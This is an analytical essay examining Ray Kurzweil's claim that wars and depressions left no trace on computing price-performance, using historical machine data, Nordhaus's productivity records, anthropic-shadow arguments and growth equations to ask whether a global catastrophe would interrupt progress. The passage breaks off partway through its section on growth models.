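# Would a global catastrophe interrupt exponential technological progress?

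## What did Kurzweil claim, and what would it mean for progress to survive a catastrophe?

Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor and futurist, has argued for decades that information technology improves exponentially and that outside events barely affect this improvement. He expects it to lead, around 2045, to a technological singularity, a period of change so fast that it transforms human life irreversibly. He says the world wars and the Great Depression did not disturb the trend in computing. A global catastrophe usually means an event that severely damages human welfare or population across the world, and none on the largest scale has happened since people began building computers. Judging whether progress would survive one requires evidence about computing, economies and earlier collapses. It also requires a definition of "survive", since progress could keep its old rate and still reach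 a given level decades late.

### Exponential growth and the law of accelerating returns

A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor in every equal stretch of time, and the time it takes to double is its doubling time. Kurzweil usually measures price-performance, the amount of computation that a unit of money buys, normally in calculations per second per constant dollar. If a dollar buys 100 calculations per second today and that figure doubles every two years, a dollar will buy 3,200 after ten years and 102,400 after twenty. In *Ray Kurzweil Interview* (Spicer, 2009), Kurzweil illustrates this growth by comparing thirty steps of ordinary counting, which reach 30, with thirty doublings, which reach a billion.

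On an ordinary chart, the dollar example looks almost flat for years and then shoots upward. On a logarithmic chart, where each equal step up the vertical axis multiplies the quantity by ten, the same numbers form a straight line whose slope shows the growth rate. A logarithmic chart also makes setbacks look small. If it covers a trillionfold gain, its vertical axis has twelve steps, and a halving takes up about 2.5 per cent of its height. A four-year standstill in the dollar example would leave the amount at a quarter of what it would otherwise have been, which takes up about 5 per cent of the height, so a viewer could easily miss either setback.

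In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) attributes the growth to a law of the same name, which he presents as a property of every evolutionary process, including technology. Each stage of such a process produces more capable methods, which are used to create the next stage, so the next stage comes sooner. Engineers designed the first computers on paper and assembled them by hand; later engineers used computers to do much of the design work. People also spend more on computing as it gets cheaper, and that spending speeds up improvement, so the growth rate itself increases. By his figures, computer speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years from then until 1966, and every year by 2001.

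The evidence for the later part of that acceleration is weaker than the evidence for the growth itself. In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil put the doubling time at about sixteen months, which agrees with his statement that a dollar then bought about 11,200 times as much computing power as in 2005. That is longer than the earlier figure of one year. The two figures may rest on differently built series, but if they are comparable, the growth rate had stopped rising.

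No single way of building computers could have kept the growth going for a century, and Kurzweil does not suppose that one did. He speaks of five successive paradigms, or basic methods:

- electromechanical calculators, such as those that processed the 1890 United States census
- machines built from relays, which he illustrates with Alan Turing's wartime codebreaking
- vacuum-tube computers, one of which CBS used to predict Eisenhower's election in 1952
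- computers built from separate transistors
- integrated circuits, which put many transistors on one chip

Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, describes only the last of these. Each paradigm follows an S-curve, growing slowly, then quickly, then levelling off as the method nears its limits. The long exponential is a chain of such curves. Kurzweil (2004), in *Kurzweil's Law (aka Law of Accelerating Returns)*, described how one paradigm gives way to the next. Engineers in the 1950s kept shrinking vacuum tubes until any smaller tube would no longer hold a vacuum. By then, around 1960, transistors already had a strong market in portable radios. As a method matures, pressure for a replacement builds and research money flows to the successor. This is a plausible account of how the handovers happened in a working economy. It implies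 that a handover needs investors, and customers who will pay for an immature product, and a large enough catastrophe could leave the world short of both.

Kurzweil thinks the evolutionary process is unlikely to run out of resources, because the two it depends on are "relatively unbounded". One is the order the process has accumulated, meaning information that fits a purpose, such as the survival of an organism. The other is the chaos of the surroundings, which supplies variety to choose from. In biology, this variety comes from mutations and changing environments, and in technology, it comes from human ingenuity and shifting markets. He therefore sees disorder as an input to evolution, which partly explains why he treats crises so lightly.

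Kurzweil expects the acceleration to lead to the singularity, which he called "a rupture in the fabric of human history" in 2001. By 2024 he had made the idea more specific, predicting that people will merge with artificial intelligence and so multiply their own intelligence millions of times. He stressed that the word is a metaphor and that rates of change will not become infinite. He also kept to two dates, 2029 for a machine that can pass as human in a text conversation and 2045 for the singularity. A disaster could make these dates wrong without stopping progress for good.

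### What he said about wars, depressions and asteroids

Kurzweil's confidence predates most of his remarks on particular shocks. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), he titled the prologue "An Inexorable Emergence" and described acceleration as an inherent feature of technology. But he also wrote that few people would have noticed if every computer had stopped working in 1960, and that it would be a different matter in 1999.

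Two years later, and seven years before the 2008 financial crisis, Kurzweil accepted that recessions would still happen, because firms would continue to overcommit to big projects and overstock their warehouses. But he thought faster information, online purchasing and more transparent markets had weakened the business cycle, so that future recessions were likely to be "shallow and short lived" while underlying growth continued at a double exponential rate.

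In his talk *The Intelligent Universe*, Kurzweil (2002) noted that large asteroids strike the Earth every few tens of millions of years and seem to have affected the course of evolution. He said this is "not going to happen again" because people will see the next one coming and destroy it, though he added that they would not quite be ready if it came the following year.

He gave asteroids a different role soon afterwards, when the website Edge asked its contributors on 12 January 2004 to propose a law of nature named after themselves (Edge, 2004). Kurzweil answered that even a crisis like the great asteroid impacts increases chaos only temporarily and ends by deepening the order that evolution creates. He was defending his law against an objection based on the second law of thermodynamics, under which disorder in a closed system cannot decrease. He replied that evolution is an open system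 and draws on the disorder around it. He was referring to the history of life, where recovery takes millions of years and favours whatever species happen to survive.

Kurzweil gave his claim about economies its definite form in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, the appendix to his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*. The appendix treats recessions, including the Great Depression, as a fairly weak cycle on top of exponential growth. After each one, Kurzweil wrote, the economy "snaps back" to where it would have been had the slump never occurred. This is a demanding claim, because an economy that has fallen behind can rejoin its earlier course only by growing faster than normal for some years.

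Kurzweil made his strongest claim about computing. In an interview for the Computer History Museum in California, he told Spicer that he had plotted computers back to the 1890 census and found a smooth progression over 110 years. He said the amount of computation a dollar buys had risen a trillionfold in a century, and he saw no sign in the data of the Depression, either world war or the Cold War. He repeated the point in a conversation with the magazine editor Nicholas Thompson, published as the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Future of Artificial Intelligence and its Impact on Society*. The transcript is undated, but he counts 36 years from 1981, which puts it in 2017. This time he also cited a forecast he had made in 1981, when he plotted the data up to 1980 and projected the curve to 2050. He said computing was now "exactly where it should be".

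A forecast that holds for 36 years is better evidence than a trend line fitted to past data, and Kurzweil was right to emphasize it. But nothing on the scale of a world war happened in those years, so the forecast's success supports extrapolation in fairly calm times and is little evidence of whether progress would survive a catastrophe.

Three separate claims run through these statements, and they concern different things:

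- Wars and the Depression left no mark on the price-performance of computing.
- Economies return to their earlier course after a slump.
- Asteroid impacts in the end deepened the order that biological evolution creates.

Evidence for one of these claims is not evidence for the others. National output can plunge in a depression while engineers keep finding cheaper ways to calculate, and the success of mammals after the dinosaurs has no bearing on either. The claim about computing rests on a chart of only 49 machines from the whole twentieth century. It is also hard to reconcile with Kurzweil's own equations, in which knowledge grows with the money spent on computing.

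Kurzweil does not say in any of these passages that a future global catastrophe would leave the trend intact. Attributing that view to him means extending what he says about past shocks to later and larger ones. He comes closest in the asteroid talk, where he expects technology to prevent the impact but does not say that progress would continue after one.

### The dangers he concedes

Kurzweil has written at some length about disasters, mostly those that technology makes possible. In 2001 he noted that enough nuclear weapons existed to end all mammalian life on the planet. He expected that a routine college laboratory would soon have the means to create pathogens more dangerous than those weapons. He also took seriously the possibility that nanobots, robots about the size of blood cells, could copy themselves without restraint and endanger everything physical, living or not.

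His case for optimism in that essay relies on the history of computer viruses. When self-copying programs appeared, people feared they would wreck the networks they spread through, but defences developed and the damage stayed small compared with the networks' benefits. He argued that people would respond far more seriously to replicators that can kill. The obvious weakness in this analogy is that defenders learned from thousands of computer attacks that did limited harm, but might get no practice against a pathogen able to kill a large part of humanity.

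Kurzweil was equally doubtful that people would stop on purpose. He argued that giving up technological advance would be "economic suicide" for individuals, companies and nations, and that abandoning a broad field would only drive it underground, into the hands of less responsible people. He did favour narrower limits, such as an agreement among nanotechnologists not to build machines that can replicate in a natural environment.

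At the Council on Foreign Relations, Kurzweil described the downsides of technology as existential and recalled school drills in which children hid under their desks to prepare for nuclear war. He was optimistic that humanity would come through, but less optimistic that it would avoid "difficult episodes". His example was the Second World War, in which, he said, 50 million people died and the technology of the time made matters worse. This is the same war that he could not find on his price-performance curve. He thinks the curve can stay smooth through a human catastrophe, and he seems not to regard it as a measure of how well things went.

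Kurzweil came closest to a conditional forecast in 2024. He wrote that people will transform life on Earth for the better by 2045 if they meet the scientific, ethical, social and political challenges, but that if they fail, "our very survival is in question". He lists a devastating pandemic and a chain reaction of self-replicating machines among the possible causes. He therefore does not claim that progress would survive every catastrophe, but he does not address the intermediate case, in which a disaster kills a tenth or a half of humanity and the survivors try to carry on.

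Other writers state the condition in the forecast itself. In *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers argued that human-level AI will come before long, and greater-than-human AI soon after it, "absent defeaters". He defined defeaters as anything that prevents intelligent systems from using their capacity to create further intelligent systems, such as disasters, disinclination and active prevention. By "before long" he meant within centuries, so his timetable could still be right if a catastrophe set research back by fifty years, while Kurzweil's could not.

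Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, two researchers who worked on the risks of advanced AI, took a similar position in *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import* (2012). They listed obstacles that could slow progress toward AI: the end of Moore's law, the exhaustion of easy discoveries, a collapse of society that would stall science, and a loss of the desire to build such systems. But predicting that AI will come unless a disaster intervenes leaves open how bad the disaster must be. Kurzweil's claim about computing, if it is correct, would partly answer that question, because it would mean that a world war is not bad enough.

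### Six possible outcomes

Much of the disagreement about catastrophe and progress comes from loose use of words like "interrupt" and "recover". It helps to compare progress after a shock with the old path, the course the trend would otherwise have followed. Suppose again that price-performance doubles every two years. A roughly thousandfold gain takes ten doublings, so on the old path it arrives in year 20. The table uses invented numbers to show how a shock in year 0 could affect that date.

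| Outcome | What happens after the shock | When the thousandfold gain arrives |
|---|---|---|
| No trace | Growth continues as before | Year 20 |
| Snap-back | Growth stops for four years, then doublings take 1.6 years until the trend rejoins the old path | Year 20 |
| Delay | Growth stops for five years, then resumes at the old rate | Year 25 |
| Slowdown | Each doubling takes three years from then on | Year 30 |
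| Regression | Price-performance drops to about a thousandth of its former level, then grows at the old rate | Year 40 at the earliest |
| Permanent end | Growth never resumes | Never |

Kurzweil claims that catastrophes leave no trace on the growth of computing, and that economies fall but then return to their old path. His remark on asteroids fits neither pattern, because it implies that evolution eventually rises above its old path.

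Delay causes the most confusion. After the five-year stop, every milestone comes five years late, and a dollar always buys less than a fifth of what it would have bought on the old path. Yet the line on a logarithmic chart has exactly its old slope, so a defender of the trend can fairly say that exponential growth survived. A slowdown may look milder at first but is worse in the long run. Growth is still exponential, but price-performance is about a tenth of the old path's in year 20 and about a hundredth in year 40.

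Kurzweil calculated that if the brain needed a thousand times more computation than he had assumed, machines would match it only about nine years later; a factor of a million would delay this by 17 years and a factor of a billion by around 24. By the same conversion, losing 99.9 per cent of price-performance would mean a nine-year delay, but only if growth restarted at once and at the rate his curve gives for that date. A catastrophe, unlike an error in estimating the brain's computation, may also take away factories and engineers, which is why the table lists regression separately from a long delay. A society's old growth rate is a poor guide to how soon it can regain lost skills, tools and suppliers.

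Whether progress survives a catastrophe also depends on how it is measured, because price-performance can hold up while the total amount of computing collapses. The chart in the 2024 book plots the best price-performance that anyone had achieved, so it leaves out how many machines are running and who can afford them. One surviving laboratory with a slightly better design could keep that line rising even if most of the world's industry were destroyed. That would do little for Kurzweil's larger forecast, because in his theory progress also depends on people devoting growing resources to computing.

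### How large were the past shocks?

The disasters in the record behind Kurzweil's claims cover a narrow range when measured by deaths. His figure of 50 million deaths in the Second World War is about 2 per cent of the roughly 2.3 billion people then alive, and higher estimates bring the share to around 3 per cent. The First World War killed roughly 1 per cent of humanity. Estimates for the 1918 influenza pandemic vary widely, from about 1 per cent to 5 per cent. The Depression and the Cold War, which he also mentions, can't be usefully compared by death toll, because the Depression was an economic collapse and the Cold War never became the war that people feared.

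Projected death tolls from a full-scale nuclear war between the United States and Russia are far outside that range. In the worst cases, more than half of humanity dies, mostly from famine after smoke darkens the sky. That would be at least ten times the share of humanity killed by any event in the history of computing, even if the highest estimate for the 1918 influenza is right, and that history includes no event of intermediate size.

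Death tolls are an imperfect measure of damage to technology. The world wars killed tens of millions while governments spent heavily on codebreaking and weapons research, and a failure of trade or electricity could shut down chip factories while killing few people at first. Still, even if Kurzweil is entirely right about the twentieth century, he has shown only that progress in computing can survive the loss of a few per cent of the world's people, in wars that left at least one large industrial economy, the United States, mostly undamaged.

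## Do the computing records show that wars and depressions left no trace?

Kurzweil's claim that wars and depressions did not disturb computing is based on a chart in *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. He chose 49 notable machines from the twentieth century and plotted their price-performance, in calculations per second for $1,000, listing the figures in an endnote. The chart has no machines from the First World War and none between 1928 and 1939. It has several from the Second World War, one of them far above the trend.

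### The first ten machines

The table lists the ten earliest machines, with price-performance given per million dollars to keep the numbers readable. The last column compares each machine with a formula that Kurzweil published in 2001 to fit the century's data. By this formula, $1,000 buys 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11) calculations per second in a given year. A ratio of 1 would put the machine exactly on the curve.

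| Year | Machine | Calculations per second per million 1998 dollars | Ratio to Kurzweil's curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1900 | Analytical Engine | 0.0058 | 0.58 |
| 1908 | Hollerith Tabulator | 0.13 | 3.1 |
| 1911 | Monroe Calculator | 0.058 | 0.79 |
| 1919 | IBM Tabulator | 1.1 | 2.9 |
| 1928 | National Ellis 3000 | 0.70 | 0.25 |
| 1939 | Zuse 2 | 8.5 | 0.18 |
| 1940 | Bell Calculator Model 1 | 14 | 0.23 |
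| 1941 | Zuse 3 | 46 | 0.57 |
| 1943 | Colossus | 5,300 | 37 |
| 1946 | ENIAC | 800 | 2.3 |

The records include no machines between 1911 and 1919, a gap that spans the First World War. A line drawn across that gap shows only that the later machine was better than the earlier one, and the size of the gain depends on which earlier machine is chosen. The 1919 tabulator gave 18 times as much computation per dollar as the Monroe machine of 1911, but only 8 times as much as the Hollerith machine of 1908.

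The figures from before and after the Depression give Kurzweil some support. The 1928 machine performed as well as his curve predicts for about 1922, and the 1939 machine as well as it predicts for the middle of 1932. Machines were therefore about six years behind the curve in 1928 and six and a half in 1939, so the lag hardly grew. But the figures would be the same if designers had lost five years after 1929 and made them up by 1939. Because the chart includes no machine between 1928 and 1939, we can't tell from it whether progress continued steadily through the Depression or slowed and then caught up.

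The earliest point on the chart is Charles Babbage's Analytical Engine, a programmable mechanical computer that nobody built. Babbage designed it in the 1830s and refined it until he died in 1871. Kurzweil placed it in 1900, when he judged that its mechanical technology had become feasible, and gave it a price of a million dollars and an addition time of nine seconds. The trend appears even without this machine. Fitting a straight line to the logarithms for the seven machines from 1908 to 1941 gives a doubling time of 4.1 years, and adding Babbage's machine shortens it to 3.8. But the Analytical Engine supplies the chart's lowest value and its only figure from before 1908. The 1999 list has no machine from the 1890 census, where Kurzweil later said his record began.

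The Second World War does show in the computing records. Colossus, which British codebreakers used, gave about 115 times as much computation per dollar as the German engineer Konrad Zuse's third machine had two years earlier, a gain of nearly seven doublings. No later machine in Kurzweil's table beat it until the Univac 1103 in 1953, so the best price-performance did not improve for ten years, mostly in peacetime. The comparison is rough, because Colossus was a secret machine for a special task and never had a market price. Even so, a smooth curve drawn through the data shows neither the hundredfold jump nor the ten-year standstill.

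### How a lost few years can disappear

Plotting only notable machines hides years without progress. Machines often become notable by improving on earlier ones, so a year in which nobody launched a better machine may add no point to the chart. A yearly survey of the machines on sale would have shown no improvement that year. If the Depression led manufacturers to cancel new models, Kurzweil's chart would probably show a gap like the one between 1928 and 1939.

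The vertical axis also makes losses look small. Suppose a shock around 1930 had stopped progress for two years. By Kurzweil's formula, price-performance was growing by about 28 per cent a year at that time, so after the stoppage a dollar would have bought 39 per cent less computation than it would have without the shock. The best machine on his list outperforms the worst by a factor of 23 trillion, so the axis has to span about fourteen powers of ten. The loss would cover 1.5 per cent of its height, or about two millimetres on a chart 15 centimetres tall.

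The points are too scattered to reveal a two-year delay. Half of the first ten machines are above or below the curve by a factor of three or more, and a factor of three equals more than four years of growth at the 1930 rate. The scatter continues after the war. The DEC PDP-1 and the IBM 1620, both from 1960, differ a hundredfold in price-performance. Even a five-year delay would be hard to establish from one or two machines.

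Kurzweil then fitted a fourth-order polynomial, a formula containing powers of time up to the fourth, which has only five adjustable numbers to describe 98 years. Such a curve can bend gently over decades, but it cannot fall and recover within five years and still follow the rest of the points. A short stoppage would therefore leave a few points below the curve, where they would look like ordinary scatter. Kurzweil wanted to know whether growth was roughly exponential, and the method works for that. He showed that a nearly straight line on a logarithmic chart fits a century of very different machines, which is a remarkable result. To test for the effect of a war or a slump, he would have had to check how far the points in particular years fell from the curve.

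### Nordhaus's record and the wartime break

In *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (2007), the Yale economist Nordhaus assembled a much larger record, with 253 devices. His unit of computer power is that of a person who can add two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiply two in 80 seconds. He rated machines up to about 1944 by how fast they could add, because virtually all commercial machines of that time did nothing else. For machines from the next thirty years he used a formula that also counted features such as memory, and for later ones he used standard test programs. His costs include labour as well as capital.

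Nordhaus found that performance had improved between 1.7 trillion and 76 trillion times since manual computing, depending on the measure, with a major break in the trend around the Second World War. In *The Progress of Computing* (2002), an earlier version of the study, he estimated that efficiency rose perhaps tenfold in the century before the war, or about 2.3 per cent a year, doubling every thirty years. From 1900 to the time of writing, it rose one to five trillion times. Even if the entire tenfold gain came after 1900, efficiency must have grown by at least 50 per cent a year in the sixty or so years after the war.

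Early progress was slow. In a test that the Burroughs Adding Machine Company published in 1909, a clerk using one of its machines took a minute and a half to add figures that took nine minutes by hand. Burroughs claimed only this sixfold gain, even though it had an interest in reporting a large one.

The machines in Kurzweil's data improve much faster than this before the war, by a factor of 66 between 1908 and 1939. The difference probably comes from what each author counts as cost. Kurzweil divides a machine's speed by its purchase price. But when a clerk had to key in every number, wages made up much of the cost of a calculation, and a cheaper machine did not reduce them. So the steady growth he finds in the early decades seems to depend partly on leaving out the operator's wages.

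Nordhaus also estimated how many calculating devices manufacturers made, which provides some data for the gap that Kurzweil's chart leaves around the First World War. He put production at about 120,000 in the decade from 1901 and 780,000 in the decade from 1911. The industry clearly came through the war well, though a ten-year total could hide a bad year or two. The figures also measure output, whereas Kurzweil's claim is about price-performance.

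The break does not by itself show that the Second World War raised the growth rate, because the move towards automatic computing had begun earlier. Zuse applied for a patent in April 1936, and the Bell relay calculator dates from 1940, before the United States entered the war. Governments did pay for Colossus and for ENIAC, an American machine that the army wanted for ballistics, and both used vacuum tubes, which switch much faster than relays. But the war hindered Zuse. The German government withdrew his funding partway through, and an officer explained that he could not see what there was to calculate, since German aircraft were already the best in the world.

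The fast growth also lasted for decades, which is evidence against the war as its main cause. Military money could explain a jump in the 1940s, but it could not by itself explain several decades of improvement at around 50 per cent a year. Electronics is a better explanation, because it gave engineers a technology they could keep improving for generations. They would probably have applied it to calculation even without a war, perhaps some years later. The war may therefore have made the break happen earlier without causing the growth that followed.

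Part of the break could come from the measurements, since Nordhaus changes his measure of computing power at almost the same date. An error in linking addition times to the later formula could make the wartime jump look too large or too small, but it could not produce the rapid growth that continued for decades afterward.

Nordhaus's data are hard to reconcile with a smooth progression through the war, because the largest change of pace in his record coincides with the largest war in history. Computing progress sped up, so the change does not support the view that catastrophes slow it down. But it shows that the trend can shift suddenly, and Kurzweil's curve replaces the abrupt change with a gradual acceleration.

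The financial crisis of 2008 does not seem to have caused a lasting slowdown in computing progress. In *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, Coyle and Hampton (2023) extended Nordhaus's approach to 2022 using performance and price data for computer processors. They fitted a line to the logarithm of price-performance and let its slope change in 2005 and again in 2015. The cost of computation kept falling rapidly until the mid-2010s, when the decline slowed.

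This test fits a line that can bend only in 2005 and 2015, so it would average out a stoppage of a year or two after 2008. Coyle and Hampton chose 2005 because shrinking a transistor had stopped reducing its power use in proportion around 2004, and clock speeds stalled soon afterwards. They chose 2015 to space the dates roughly evenly.

The same kind of equation would work for 1914 or 1929 if there were enough machines to estimate it. It would also need a term for a sudden drop, because a delay lowers the line without changing its slope.

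### Moore's law and S-curves

Some critics have questioned the trend itself. Ilkka Tuomi, a Finnish researcher, argued in *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law* (2002) that writers had stretched Moore's observation about chip manufacturing into claims about processor performance and the whole economy, and that these popular versions of the law did not fit the evidence. Kurzweil had already addressed this kind of objection in his 2001 essay. He preferred computing speed per unit cost to transistor counts because it also captures improvements in computer design, such as processing several instructions at once. That is a reasonable defence of exponential growth in general, but it has no bearing on the wars or the Depression, because integrated circuits date only from 1958.

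In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (2012), the physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis objected more broadly that every natural process that seems to grow exponentially is in the early part of an S-curve. The simplest S-curve has the equation X(t) = M / (1 + e^(−α(t − t₀))), where M is the ceiling, t₀ the midpoint in time and α the steepness. Growth at any moment is proportional both to the level already reached and to the amount left below the ceiling. Early on, the amount left hardly changes, so the curve is almost indistinguishable from an exponential. By the time the process has reached 13 per cent of its ceiling, the exponential is 15 per cent above the S-curve, and only about a sevenfold increase remains.

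Modis argues that Kurzweil's chain of S-curves, one for each method of computing, lies inside a larger S-curve that also levels off. This is plausible over the very long run, but his attempt to predict when transistor counts would level off failed. He allowed for at most an eightfold rise from 2012, when Intel's largest processors had about three billion transistors. Nvidia's H100, an AI processor released in 2022, has 80 billion.

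Modis's most relevant example is world population. He fitted an S-curve to the figures from 1900 to 2009 and called the agreement astonishing, given the epidemics and the two world wars in that period. The wars did affect population, but the curve stayed smooth because the deaths were a small share of the total and spread over several years, while births continued in most of the world. A smooth curve for computing likewise does not rule out losses from a war, especially when the chart has far fewer data points than a population record.

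Modis also warned against judging a fit by how closely the data and the line correlate. Two straight lines correlate perfectly even if one is almost vertical and the other almost flat. He thought Kurzweil had made this mistake with American output, by laying a wide straight band over gently curving data.

### From past shocks to larger ones

If Kurzweil is right about price-performance, and no war or slump held it back for long, geography would explain much of the reason. Of the 49 machines, 44 come from the United States, where factories escaped bombing and occupation. The exceptions are Babbage's unbuilt engine, Zuse's two machines, Colossus, and EDSAC, a British computer from 1949.

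On Kurzweil's list, a chart of German machines alone would have two points, from 1939 and 1941, and then stop. An air raid on Berlin destroyed Zuse's third machine in 1943, and by Kurzweil's account even the Allies ignored Zuse after the war. The world's record kept rising because engineers in Britain and the United States were working on the same problems. This is evidence of resilience, but that resilience depended on one industrial country being able to carry on when another could not. A catastrophe that destroyed industry everywhere would remove that safeguard.

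No such catastrophe happened in the twentieth century, but that is only limited evidence about how likely one is. If a worldwide industrial collapse had a 1 per cent chance of happening each year, there would still be a 37 per cent chance of a century without one. A century without a collapse is therefore strong evidence against a risk of 10 per cent a year, but only weak evidence against a risk of 1 per cent.

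The computing records cover a century without a global collapse, so they provide almost no evidence about the effects of one. Suppose one theory is that computing would return to its old path within ten years of losing every chip factory, and another is that it would never return. Both predict the same chart for a century in which the factories survived, so the chart gives no reason to prefer either theory, however long and smooth the line is.

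Smaller shocks probably help little in deciding between the theories, because there is good reason to expect damage to rise sharply past a threshold rather than in proportion to the size of the shock. A country that loses its computer industry can buy machines abroad and learn from foreign engineers, as long as some other country still has an industry. If none does, the survivors would have to rebuild without that help, and the world wars are weak evidence of how well they would manage.

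### The anthropic shadow and the asteroid

The past may be misleadingly reassuring for another reason. Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom argued in *Anthropic Shadow* (2010) that observers cannot find in their own past a catastrophe that would have prevented them from existing. If they estimate risks from their history alone, they may underestimate the disasters most likely to destroy them.

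For example, suppose that half of all life-bearing planets suffer a giant impact during some period, and that observers later evolve on only one in ten of those planets but on all the others. Out of 200 planets, 100 are hit and 10 of those produce observers, as do all 100 that escape. Only 10 of the 110 planets with observers, or 9 per cent, have an impact in their record, although the true chance of one was 50 per cent.

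In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), the philosopher Teruji Thomas disputes the lesson, denying that these unobservable histories bias estimates of risk in the way that survivorship bias does, as when someone judges the danger of a voyage by asking only the sailors who returned. Suppose that an impact always prevents observers, and that its chance is either 10 per cent or 50 per cent. Observers find no past impact in either case, but they exist on 90 per cent of planets in the safer case and on 50 per cent in the more dangerous one. Someone who counts their own existence as evidence should therefore favour the safer case by nine to five, as an outsider would after watching the planet survive.

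Philosophers still disagree about whether our existence counts as evidence in this way, but much of the argument about computing does not depend on the answer. The anthropic shadow is strongest for events that leave no observers. A catastrophe that killed half of humanity in 1962 would have left more than a billion people to record it, so its absence from history is mostly ordinary evidence.

A weaker form of selection does apply to Kurzweil's chart. If there had been a nuclear war in 1962, the survivors might not have been able to publish a chart of computer prices running to 1998, so such a chart is more likely to exist in a history without that war. Even if Thomas is right that the absence of such wars is unbiased evidence about how often they happen, the record can't show how they would affect computing, because it doesn't include one.

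Kurzweil's asteroid argument does not fill this gap, even though the impact of 65 million years ago was far more destructive than any war. In the 1999 book, Kurzweil wrote that a catastrophe "only sidesteps an evolutionary process", which then continues unabated, "unless the entire process is wiped out". With that exception, the argument is only that progress will survive any event that does not end it, so it cannot be used to predict which events would end it.

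Selection matters more here, because the only beings who can discuss an ancient impact are those on planets where intelligent life came afterwards. They will always find that evolution recovered, whether recovery is nearly certain or extremely rare. If humanity's existence counts as evidence, it favours the view that impacts of this size leave life able to produce intelligence. But that is a single case, and it supports a much weaker conclusion than Kurzweil's claim that the disaster increased order. Testing his claim would require a comparison with an Earth that the asteroid missed.

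Kurzweil's wider theory further weakens the comparison, because he also holds that technology is inevitable once life has taken hold on a planet. If so, a technological species would have appeared without the impact, and the asteroid can at most have changed the date. He says that it appears to have hastened the rise of mammals, which may be true, but that does not establish that intelligence arrived any sooner.

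The example is also a poor guide to human affairs because of the time involved. The impact came sixty-five million years before the first computers, and the dinosaurs never regained their position, though evolution continued through other animals. Evolution would still continue if a human civilisation suffered the same fate, but every date in Kurzweil's forecast would be wrong.

The animals that survived the impact also had an advantage that the survivors of an industrial collapse would lack. By Kurzweil's account, mammals had lived alongside dinosaurs for well over 100 million years. Each surviving animal had complete instructions in its DNA for making more of its kind, and a living body able to carry them out. Kurzweil compares technology's written records to that genetic code, but people have to read and understand a computer chip's design, then obtain the machines and materials it calls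 for, many of which come from factories.

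## What do growth equations predict after a shock?

The computing records contain no shock on the scale of a global catastrophe, but we can use equations for technological growth to calculate the effect of losing half the knowledge or half the researchers. Kurzweil's simplest equation predicts that losing knowledge would put progress permanently behind schedule, but only by a short time. A model that many economists use predicts that lost knowledge would be recovered, but that losing researchers could delay progress permanently.

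### Kurzweil's first model

*The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* starts with two quantities. V is the price-performance of computing, and W is the world's knowledge of how to design and build computers. Kurzweil assumes that price-performance is proportional to knowledge, and that computers add to knowledge in proportion to their power:

V = c₁W

dW/dt = c₂V

Here dW/dt is how fast knowledge grows, and c₁ and c₂ are constants. Putting the first equation into the second gives dW/dt = c₁c₂W. Knowledge therefore grows by the same percentage every year, whatever its level, and doubles every ln 2/(c₁c₂) years, where ln 2 is about 0.69.

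Suppose a disaster destroys a fraction f of W. The survivors have as much knowledge as the world had some years earlier, and growth resumes from there at the old rate. They stay behind the old path by a fixed number of years:

delay = doubling time × log₂(1/(1 − f))

With the one-year doubling time that Kurzweil gave in 2005, losing half of all knowledge about computers sets progress back by one year. Losing 90 per cent sets it back by 3.3 years, and losing 99.9 per cent by about ten.

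This supports Kurzweil's view in one important way, because exponential growth resumes after any loss short of total. Even a loss of 99.9 per cent would move his date for the singularity only from 2045 to about 2055. But the equation gives no reason to expect computing to snap back, because the percentage growth rate is always c₁c₂, even after a loss. Right after deriving this equation, Kurzweil claims that economies snap back, but he does not derive the claim from it. The claim is compatible with the equation only if a recession does not affect W.

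### Kurzweil's second model

Kurzweil then adds N, the resources devoted to computing, which he assumes grow exponentially. Knowledge grows according to dW/dt = c₁c₂NW, so its percentage growth rate, c₁c₂N, rises as these resources increase.

Suppose that W doubles every year at the time of the disaster, that N doubles every 20 years, and that the disaster destroys half of W but leaves N on its old path. W then grows by the same percentage each year as it would have without the disaster, so it stays at half its old-path level. But its doubling time keeps falling, so the delay shrinks from about a year at first to six months after 20 years and three months after 40. If N also falls for a while and then fully returns to its old path, the missed research makes the proportional loss larger, but the delay still shrinks towards zero. The falling doubling time also explains why, in Kurzweil's estimates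 for the brain, each extra factor of a thousand adds fewer years than the one before.

A lasting loss of resources is much worse. If N halves and then grows only at its old rate, spending stays 20 years behind where it would have been. Knowledge falls behind gradually. It is about eight years behind after 20 years and nearly 14 years behind after 40, and the delay approaches 20 years. By Kurzweil's equation, a catastrophe that destroyed no knowledge could therefore delay the singularity longer than one that destroyed 99.9 per cent of all knowledge.

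He also derives accelerating growth from the idea that knowledge becomes more valuable as it forms a larger network. This gives dW/dt = W + W ln W, with no separate term for resources. In this version, any loss of knowledge returns the world to an earlier point on the same curve, and the delay never shrinks. Both derivations produce double exponential growth in calm times, but they predict different recoveries after a disaster. The delay shrinks in the version with N only because spending rises with time regardless of how much knowledge is lost.

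Sandberg questions that schedule in *An overview of models of technological singularity*. He asks why resources would not grow with knowledge, since knowledge makes the economy richer, and points out that any such feedback would make growth infinite in finite time. With this feedback, a loss of knowledge would also reduce the resources available for recovery.

The second model also fits the past poorly. Kurzweil's doubling times imply that the growth rate tripled during the twentieth century. If the growth rate is proportional to N, resources must also have tripled. He puts them at about a trillion dollars a year in 2005, which would imply more than 300 billion a year early in the century, when the industry was making adding machines. Spending must have risen far more than threefold, so something offset most of the increase. Most likely, improvements became harder to find.

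### When ideas get harder to find

Economists allow for this with a more general equation:

dW/dt = k L^λ W^φ

L is research effort, which can be thought of as the number of researchers, and k is a constant. The exponent λ (lambda) is below 1 if researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent φ (phi) measures how existing knowledge affects new discoveries. If φ is 1 and L is constant, the equation is Kurzweil's first model. If φ is between 0 and 1, existing knowledge helps new discoveries, but not enough to keep the percentage growth rate steady without more researchers. If φ is negative, each discovery makes the next one harder.

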